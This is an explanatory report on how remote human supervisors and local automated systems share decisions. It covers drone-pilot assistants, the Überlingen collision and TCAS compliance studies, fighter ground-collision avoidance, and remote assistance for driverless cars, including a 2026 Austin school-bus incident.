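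Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots acted on the battery fault and five on the weather. With it, all ten acted on both. In the weather runs, the pilots who acted took an average of 34 seconds to do so with the assistant and 67 seconds without it. The 67-second average leaves out the five pilots who never acted, so it understates the difference.

In both versions, the pilots had local information about battery levels and weather on their screens, but they had to keep checking it. The assistant helped by directing their attention, which is different from supplying a force reading that the supervisor could not otherwise see.

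Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both assisted runs. The tenth acted before the assistant made one. Only half previewed the first play before carrying it out. Skipping the preview was harmless here because the researchers had scripted each risk and matched the recommended play to it. If the assistant had recommended landing a healthy drone, the same habit would have led pilots to defer when they shouldn't. A useful next test would include some bad recommendations and record whether pilots who previewed them were more likely to refuse.

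The pilots rated their awareness almost the same with and without the assistant, 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46, even though most had missed the battery fault without it. This suggests that people may feel well informed even when they have missed something. Their ratings of workload and trust did not differ significantly either. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, planned a more direct test of awareness, in which participants watch recordings of several aircraft and researchers interrupt them with a memory task and ask questions at random moments to check what they know.

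Trust also matters because designers may use it to decide how much authority to give the automation. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest automating more steps of a play as trust in the system grows. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had ten experienced drone operators watch recordings of 6 or 12 drones delivering parcels, then say whether they would rather do each part of the job themselves or leave it to automation. Operators who trusted automation more preferred to give it the departure, delivery and return flight. Workload and self-confidence did not reliably predict operators' preferences.

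The operators stated these preferences about a task they only watched, and the analysis counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people. Trust is also a poor reason to loosen a working agreement if nobody has checked that trust against the system's accuracy in similar conditions.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Several of these studies suggest a limit of three or four aircraft per person, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. The pilots who flew up to five aircraft said three was about the most they could comfortably manage, although they completed more targets with five. One of the operators who watched the parcel drones called four the cutoff. Earlier estimates cited by Porat and colleagues ranged from 4 or 5 vehicles when the operator controlled them to 12 when the operator mostly monitored them.

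A study from NASA's Langley Research Center drew attention for a similar number. According to Aerospace America, the researchers concluded that going from 4 to 10 aircraft would fundamentally change the operator's task and probably require a new display. Operators shown still pictures of a 10-aircraft display worried that they couldn't pay enough attention to everything on it. A consultant who attended the presentation took the study as the first practical indication that more than four aircraft becomes a problem.

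The evidence for that limit is weaker than it sounds. The team flew five drones at once, but each person watched only one. The researchers then used simulations to ask operators about supervising several. They did not measure performance rising up to four aircraft and falling beyond that. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the limit depends on what the operator has to do, and that results for one kind of operation may not apply to another. The test aircraft also differ from the ones they represent. Politowicz, Unverricht and Petty (2023) describe a Langley ground station built for research in which small drones stand in for larger aircraft, such as air taxis.

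A NASA-sponsored working group on flying several aircraft per operator has also found that no single ratio of aircraft to operators fits every operation. Aptima (2026), the contractor that runs the group, reports that the limit depends on factors including the density of nearby traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role. For example, an operator might manage ten drones over empty farmland but struggle with three near an airport.

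Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi without a pilot on board, considers one supervisor for every three aircraft essential to affordable fares, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested this ratio with NASA in simulated flights between two airports near San Francisco. The scenarios included routine flights and emergencies. Supervisors spoke directly to air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures.

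The simulation lasted four days, and Aerospace America reported Wisk's conclusion that one person could safely manage three aircraft. The teams recorded response times, delays in completing tasks, awareness and workload, but Wisk's announcement gives no figures for these and omits the number of supervisors, so outsiders cannot judge from it how close the supervisors came to their limit. NASA was more cautious in its description of the research, quoted in AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, and said only that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" in future. Wisk gave no date for moving the test from the simulator to real flights.

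If the companies publish the results, the response times will probably be more informative than the awareness ratings, because such ratings revealed little in the wildfire study. It would also help to know how often supervisors changed an aircraft's plan and whether the original plan would have worked, because a supervisor who approves everything could have a low workload and respond quickly without improving safety.

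### Testing disagreements that matter

Military pilots are beginning to direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpits. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports Shield AI's announcement that its software flew several of the US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft in formation on 26 October 2026. A few weeks earlier, the pilot of an F-22 fighter had directed another such aircraft, an FQ-44A. The formation flight shows that the software can hold several aircraft in position. To learn when a pilot should accept the software's judgement, researchers would need cases in which the pilot and the software disagreed.

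Such disagreements are hard to stage. Suppose an assistant for drone pilots is wrong once in 20 recommendations. An experiment the size of the wildfire study, with ten pilots who each receive help in two incidents, would include one wrong recommendation on average. Observing 30 wrong recommendations would take about 600 incidents, or 300 pilots. Researchers could make the assistant wrong more often, but pilots would then have good reason to trust it less, and researchers would learn little about how pilots treat a system that rarely fails.

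A simulator also removes many of the consequences of a mistake. If a pilot overrides a simulated aircraft and loses it, nobody on the ground gets hurt and she keeps her licence. It is unclear whether this makes her more or less likely to intervene. A pilot who expects blame for a crash might intervene sooner, or she might follow the system's recommendation because that will be easier to defend afterwards. The flights at Fort Ord and Fort Hunter Liggett used real vehicles, but they were meant to get the machines and the operator working together, not to create conflicts between them.

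The NASA-sponsored working group is developing simulations that could run thousands of times to find when an operation becomes unsafe. Aptima says this would let companies test their plans before seeking certification from the American aviation regulator. The simulations could also produce many more rare events than trials with pilots could. But each run needs an assumption about when the human operator will intervene and how often she will be right. If that assumption comes from pilots who received only good advice in a simulator, more runs will not correct it.

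## Collision-avoidance devices against controllers and pilots

Airline pilots already face disagreements between a supervisor and a local system that are hard to stage in a simulator. Their aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. This instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, can contradict the air traffic controller. The controller is then the distant supervisor and TCAS the local system. The pilots, who are also at the scene, have a few seconds to decide which to obey.

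### How TCAS measures, warns and coordinates

The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), on the 2002 collision over the town of Überlingen, explains how TCAS works. The device sends a radio signal to the transponders of other aircraft, which also answer radar, and times their replies. The delay gives the distance; a signal takes about 124 millionths of a second to reach an aircraft 10 nautical miles away and return. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. From a series of replies, the computer calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing and whether either is climbing or descending. It recalculates the time until their closest approach every second.

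Above 20,000 feet, TCAS first warns the pilots when the predicted time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds. It announces "traffic, traffic", and they look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet. Below 35 seconds, if the predicted vertical gap is too small, it issues a resolution advisory. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, so their advisories came when they were 7.1 miles apart.

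If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two devices coordinate their advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can raise this target to 2,500 if the gap between the aircraft is not growing fast enough, or lower it if the gap is growing faster than necessary.

The controller works from older data than the collision-avoidance device. Zurich was handling both aircraft, and its radar screen updated every 12 seconds. In that time the aircraft came 2.4 miles closer together, and one descending at 1,500 feet per minute would have lost 300 feet. A controller also has to compose an order and say it over the radio, which took the Zurich controller nearly 8 seconds on the night of the collision.

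However, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and it cannot give an advisory about one that does not transmit its altitude. It also does not receive the controller's instructions to the other crew. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, the controller knows that it should stop there, but TCAS detects only the fast climb.

The coordination assumes that both crews will obey. If the crew told to climb stays level, the gap is smaller than planned, and if it descends, it follows the other aircraft down.

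### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and their paths crossed near Überlingen.

One controller at Zurich was handling all the traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, as controllers there often did on quiet nights. Managers had tolerated this for years. Maintenance on the computers had left him without the visual conflict warning on his screen and without direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. He also had to move between two workstations because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. Controllers at Karlsruhe received a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and telephoned him eleven times but could not get through.

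TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The captain, an instructor in the right-hand seat, told the pilot flying to descend before the controller had finished speaking. With 36 seconds left, the pilot pushed the control column forward. At that moment TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

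Another pilot, seated behind the other two and with no duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled the column back, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper. Then the controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his order to descend quickly, and the captain acknowledged it. The controller added that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, but it was ahead and to the left, as the pilot without duties noticed. The pilot flying pushed the column forward again. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster, and the pilot behind repeated that the advisory was to climb.

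The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS advisory, switching off the autopilot about two seconds after it sounded. Twelve seconds later, the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. When TCAS issued an advisory to descend faster, he increased the rate to about 2,600 feet per minute. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller did not hear it. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

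BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory. The order to descend did not make a collision inevitable. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap when the paths crossed. They assume that a crew obeying TCAS takes 5 seconds to react and about 3 more to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so its aircraft would climb or descend about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available. The Tupolev actually descended about 1,100 feet.

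| | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised** | About 1,480 ft | About 740 ft |
| **Tupolev stays level** | About 740 ft | Almost none |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered** | None (the collision) | About 1,100 ft |

The controller's order would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, although the aircraft would have passed closer than the rules allowed. The TCAS advisories would also have worked if both crews had obeyed them. BFU cites simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in which the aircraft passed at a safe distance when both crews followed the first advisories. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

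In the earlier example of a car waiting to enter a lane, the supervisor had to judge whether she or the system was more likely to be right. But the Tupolev's captain could have trusted the controller for good reasons and still made the wrong choice, because the result depended on which instructions the Boeing's crew followed. Two crews who cannot consult each other need to know beforehand whether both will obey the controller or the collision-avoidance device.

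In 2002 the rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual called lookout by the crew and obedience to controllers the most important protection against collisions, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. But the operating instructions prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. Under a Russian rule, a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left at the same level had to descend, which was also what the controller wanted. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", but European guidance from 1998 advised them to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller.

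The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules, along with the staffing at Zurich, among the deeper causes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

The crews' training also differed. Both Boeing pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS, passed a test and trained with the equipment on the ground, but had no simulator practice. Their airline said that none of them had received an advisory in flight before this one. It came just after they had started the opposite manoeuvre.

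### The rule that pilots follow TCAS

ICAO now agrees that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory when it conflicts with the controller's instructions, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident. Pilots trained in the United States were already doing so. IATA, the airline association, says the crew should tell the controller about any advisory that requires them to depart from his instructions, then return to the last assigned level when TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

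The main exception is that pilots should not obey an advisory if doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger, for example by flying it into the ground. TCAS uses a radio altimeter to avoid giving dangerous advisories near the ground, and the Tupolev's instructions gave a ground-proximity warning priority over TCAS.

There is more disagreement about whether pilots may ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. American guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, allowed this if they could definitely see the aircraft that had caused the advisory and keep clear of it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) recommends obeying even when the pilots think they have the other aircraft in sight. In one of its examples, a crew misread what they saw and did not respond. In another, a crew carried on descending because they could see a light aircraft, which then turned and descended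 towards them.

Pilots may also reject an advisory because it seems to send them towards the danger. EUROCONTROL describes a crew who did not respond to an advisory to descend because another aircraft was climbing below them and they believed descending would increase the risk. Their reasoning would make sense if the other aircraft kept climbing, but when both aircraft carry TCAS, the other crew receives the opposite advisory. Under German rules in force in 2002, pilots who decided against following an advisory were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, partly because TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilots' knowledge.

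The controller's authority also changes during the manoeuvre. Under ICAO procedures that already applied in 2002, a controller who hears that a crew is following an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre until the crew returns to its earlier instructions or accepts new ones. This arrangement depends on the controller knowing about the advisory. The Zurich controller repeated his order 7 seconds after TCAS had issued both advisories, when neither crew had reported one yet. TCAS could have sent him the information automatically, but air traffic services had not activated that link.

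Engineers also changed TCAS to cope with a crew that disobeys. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could reverse an advisory, turning "climb" into "descend", but not if both aircraft were moving vertically in the same direction and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they did over Überlingen. Version 7.1 can detect that one crew is not responding correctly. It then reverses the obedient crew's advisory and changes the other crew's advisory to match what their aircraft is already doing.

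EUROCONTROL says this reversal can happen only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, that would have left about 22 seconds for a reversal. Engineers had developed an earlier form of the change before the accident, and the BFU reports that it would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had responded. The design no longer relies on both crews obeying the first advisory, but the crew that obeyed has to reverse a manoeuvre it has just begun.

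### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL report, used a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included messages that aircraft transmit when TCAS issues an advisory. The researchers analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, long enough for the pilots to respond. They could not assess 144 of these, which told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the messages did not include the limits.

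They judged the rest by two methods, with very different results.

| Type of advisory, assessed after 8 seconds | Number | Followed, method A | Opposite, method A | Followed, method B | Opposite, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Overall | | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives airlines guidance on checking their crews' compliance. Its Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. Method B estimates how far a pilot could reasonably have changed the vertical speed by the moment being checked. It allows 5 seconds to react, assumes an acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity, and tolerates a measurement error of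 300 feet per minute either way.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. If the pilots respond as the standard expects, they begin after 5 seconds and take another 5 to stop the climb. After 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute. Method A classifies the response as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing, while method B classifies it as following the advisory because the climb has slowed as much as the standard expects by then.

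Level-off advisories account for about nine in ten of the responses classified as opposite under method A. Under method B, only one of the 759 was classified as opposite. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, had explained that these pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. Method B suggests that nearly all of them were reducing it but had not finished. Before method B was available, the pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA had already repeated the 34% figure in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* as evidence of an alarming trend.

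The results after 12 seconds support this explanation. Among advisories that lasted that long, method A counted 55% as followed and method B counted 54%. Opposite responses fell to 17% under method A and stayed at 1% under method B. The two samples differ at both times, but this hardly affects the comparison. The published 55% for method B after 8 seconds comes from 894 advisories, and including all 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories gives the same percentage.

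*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, says that recordings from the aircraft may be needed to decide which method is better. Radar trackers process positions only every 4 seconds and can misjudge vertical speed. Method B is more informative about whether pilots defied TCAS, though, because it counts them as doing so only if they changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

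Pilots responded poorly to advisories to climb or descend, whichever method is used. Even under method B, only about three in ten pilots followed them after 8 seconds, and compliance was no better after 12. Another four in ten moved in the right direction but too weakly, and almost a quarter did not respond measurably.

Compliance was worst when the aircraft had been flying level, as both were over Überlingen. Method B's results include 38 level aircraft whose crews received an advisory to climb or descend. After 8 seconds, only two were following it properly, and 24 showed no measurable response. The sample is small, but it suggests that crews have particular trouble starting a manoeuvre from steady flight.

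Failing to follow an advisory could also reduce the gap. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at close encounters in which an aircraft received only one advisory. Under method A's categories, the vertical gap after a descend advisory averaged 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when they responded too weakly, and 60 feet when they went the opposite way. These averages fit the expected pattern but are imprecise because they come from only four, twelve and two cases, respectively.

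Level-off advisories did not show the same pattern. Among aircraft told to stop climbing, the average gap was 872 feet when method A classified the response as opposite and 615 feet when pilots followed the advisory. This does not mean that ignoring TCAS was safer, because many of these aircraft were going to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway, as their controllers had instructed. A pilot who knows this may see the advisory as unnecessary, and often it probably is. But the pilot cannot be sure that both crews will stop at the right level, and levelling off early does far less harm than a collision.

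Reducing unnecessary advisories may therefore improve compliance more than repeating that pilots must obey. EUROCONTROL lists the credibility of advisories among the factors that affect pilots' responses. It also discusses a function that prevents some alerts by slowing a climb or descent as the aircraft nears its assigned level.

### Why pilots do not comply

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to follow advisories. Pilots could have responded weakly because they were surprised, wanted to avoid alarming passengers, or had decided that TCAS was wrong. Only the last case is an override in the sense used here.

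EUROCONTROL's 2017 study surveyed pilots and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% of the pilots had received at least one advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those said they had not followed one. The study estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. In more than 70% of the cases where pilots had no valid reason for not complying, they did not comply because they saw what they took to be the other aircraft.

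This estimate is much lower than the radar study's, but the two measure different things. Pilots can report a decision not to obey, but they may not know that they reacted two seconds late or descended too slowly. They may also be reluctant to admit a mistake, and those who volunteer for a survey may not be typical. Earlier estimates of non-compliance ranged from 1% to 35%. The lowest came from a keyword search of European reports, while the highest included cases where pilots flew at the wrong vertical speed. Those cases accounted for 21 of the 35 percentage points. In another 11% of cases pilots did not respond, and in only 3% did they fly in the opposite direction.

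The radar results also suggest that seeing the other aircraft doesn't fully explain why pilots ignore advisories. If it were the main reason, pilots should comply less often at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly and are easier to spot. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to follow climb and descend advisories at high altitude too. Seeing the other aircraft may explain most deliberate refusals, while surprise and lack of practice could explain many of the slow or weak responses.

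Pilots have few chances to practise responding to real advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski found about one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot flying 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every eight years. Airline crews generally complied better than business, cargo and military crews, but the study does not show whether training, experience or something else explains the difference.

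These failures matter even though advisories are rare. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft in cruising flight. Seven were in the most severe category, and in two of those a crew had not followed an advisory. Only luck prevented a collision in both. The sample is too small to give a rate and includes only serious incidents, but it shows that the last protection can fail after the earlier ones have.

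Some aircraft cannot take part in the coordination. According to the summary of the radar study, an average of 122 flights a day in the same airspace had TCAS out of service. About 50 aircraft a day were flying with TCAS set to announce nearby traffic but not to issue advisories. Another crew's TCAS can still issue an advisory for avoiding such an aircraft, but the crew cannot count on that aircraft to move the other way.

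### Letting the aircraft fly the manoeuvre

If many pilots respond too slowly or weakly, one remedy is to automate the response. In a 2017 study, EUROCONTROL identified only one cockpit protection that could limit the harm when pilots fail to follow an advisory correctly: an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre, or a flight director, which displays guidance for the pilot to fly it.

An aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute changes altitude by 25 feet a second, so automating the response to remove a 5-second reaction time would add about 125 feet to the gap, or 250 feet if both aircraft respond automatically. An autopilot would also reach the required vertical speed consistently. In the radar study, method B classed 167 of the 270 responses to climb and descend advisories as weak or absent after 8 seconds, and nine as opposite to the advisory. If most of those 167 pilots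 were willing to comply, automation could help them.

An automatic response to TCAS would help less when a pilot has decided to do something else, because pilots can disconnect the autopilot. This might have happened at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew had already chosen to follow the controller, and they switched off the autopilot's pitch control, which governs climbing and descending, in the same second that TCAS told them to climb. An automatic response would have helped only if it had stayed engaged or the crew had let it take over again.

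Fighter aircraft use automation that takes control without waiting for the pilot to agree. The US Air Force began fitting its automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not acted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn.

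The system's designers ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot's flying, and only then prevent a collision. It therefore waits to act until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. A pilot who is deliberately flying low has normally pulled up by then, so the two rarely conflict. The pilot can also override the system, which matters if the terrain map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

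TCAS must act earlier than a system that prevents collisions with the ground, because another aircraft may turn, climb or descend, and both aircraft need time to build a safe gap. At cruising altitude, TCAS issues its advisory about 35 seconds before the closest approach, which gives the pilots enough time to look outside, hear from the controller and form a different plan.

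## Driverless cars and their remote assistants

When TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions, the pilots choose which to follow. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to make that choice, so its designers have to decide beforehand how its software will treat advice from someone elsewhere. American companies mostly rely on *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. The remote assistant is the supervisor and the driving software is the local system, but at most companies she gets involved only when the software requests help, and it can reject her answer.

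### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate driverless vehicles, by letter, how their remote staff worked. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other six companies also replied by letter.

Motional's letter describes a typical exchange. A robotaxi picking up a passenger meets an unusual traffic arrangement, stops, and sends the remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. She can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it calculates that this is safe. If she cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

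Motional's car offers its supervisor options and waits, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, lets its cars act before the supervisor replies. According to Waymo's letter, a car may ask for help even when it could proceed confidently, and it keeps making its own decisions until an answer arrives. The cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies.

Waymo also describes a car refusing advice for a good reason. A remote assistant suggested a path around an obstacle, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road at the assistant's suggestion. The car had newer information about the cyclist, while the assistant had a better idea of how to get past the obstacle.

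May Mobility runs driverless vehicles for cities and transit agencies. Its remote assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. This relaxes the vehicle's limits for that manoeuvre only, and the vehicle can still reject or delay it.

### Advice or remote driving

Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. A truck acts on a remote assistant's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If no assistant responds, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's remote assistants also only give advice, with one exception. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

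Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and drive it as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can drive at up to 10 mph if the car's software grants them direct access. The car must be stationary when they begin, and the software first checks the connection and the condition of the vehicle. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

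An advice-only car will stay where it is, whatever advice it gets, if it cannot find a path that its software accepts. A remote driver can move a car past that difficulty, but she sees the road after a delay. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the driver and her command takes another 0.3 seconds to return, the car will have moved about 2.7 metres before it responds, even if she reacts instantly. At 2 mph it will have moved about half a metre.

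### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, whereas several of the drone studies suggested three or four aircraft per person. The ratio is possible because Waymo's assistants answer individual requests instead of monitoring the cars, and return to a pool after each one. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines.

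These figures limit how much help the cars can receive. With seventy assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each of those hours. The assistants could therefore have spent at most about 106 seconds per ride on average, even if they never took a break. They spent some of that time on tasks such as checking whether a car was clean or dealing with the police after a collision.

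By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover about 64 cars.

None of this shows how often the cars request help, since a total of 106 seconds could be one long exchange or twenty short ones. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because they often request help when they could manage alone. The objection is fair, since a more cautious car would make more requests. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and that figure would not have the same problem.

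The share of Motional's remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. Its cars have evidently become better at getting around such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

The letters also omit how often the car and the assistant disagreed and which was right, although the companies probably have much of the data needed to find out. Waymo logs every interaction, and May Mobility searches its records for sessions that its staff could have handled better.

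### Network delay and the time to understand a scene

Markey's office compared how long a message takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | None given |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
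| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph shoulder tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office considers the differences a serious risk and notes that messages to Waymo's overseas staff take two-thirds longer than messages to its American staff. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

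When a remote assistant advises a car, network delay matters much less than the time the assistant needs to understand the scene. Waymo says that the average time between a request and its answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". Suppose the assistant takes 6 seconds to study the video and reply. Moving the assistant from Michigan to the Philippines would raise the network delay from 150 to 250 milliseconds each way, so the car would wait 6.5 seconds instead of 6.3, or about 3% longer. A clearer picture or a better-worded question would probably help more than a faster link.

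Pressure to answer quickly could also do more harm than network problems. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time taken to resolve a request. An assistant who knows this and can see traffic building up behind the car has some reason to reply before she is sure.

Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance based on stale information if that guidance conflicted with reality or created a safety risk. This safeguard works only if the car detects the conflict. The car can easily check a suggested route against a cyclist in its path, but it is harder for it to catch a remote assistant's wrong answer about what its sensors are detecting.

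### The school bus in Austin

That problem may have arisen on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

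The car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop and ask, and it would have stayed within the law if it had kept to its original caution. Instead, it deferred to a supervisor who was wrong about a fact at the scene. Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff cannot explain this error, and Waymo's typical delay to its American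 centres is only 150 milliseconds.

Being able to reject advice protects a car only if the car has grounds for rejecting it. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars refuse suggested paths that are unsafe in the current conditions. But here the assistant answered "No" rather than suggesting a path, and the road past the bus may well have looked clear. A check for obstacles would then have approved the manoeuvre even though the law forbade it. The car also asked because it was uncertain, and if its software treated the reply as settling the matter, it would have had little basis for rejecting it.

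The preliminary report does not give the car's estimate of whether the signals were active, which would help show whether accepting the assistant's answer was reasonable. Suppose the assistant answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, her errors are independent of the car's, and wrongly passing is 20 times as harmful as wrongly waiting, as in the earlier lane example. After she answers "No", the car should go only if it had previously estimated at least a 51% chance that the signals were off. If wrongly passing a loading school bus is 100 times as harmful as wrongly waiting, the minimum rises to 84%. If the car had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were on, it should have waited, because even after her answer the chance that they were on would be about one in three.

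The NTSB also does not say what the assistant saw, how long they took to respond, or whether seeing other vehicles pass the bus affected their answer. As of March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses because of an error in their own software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, traces the problem to software released in August 2025. A car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and finished updating its cars on 17 November. A supervisor who told the car to stay would have been right in those cases, whereas in January the car had stopped correctly and its supervisor made the mistake.

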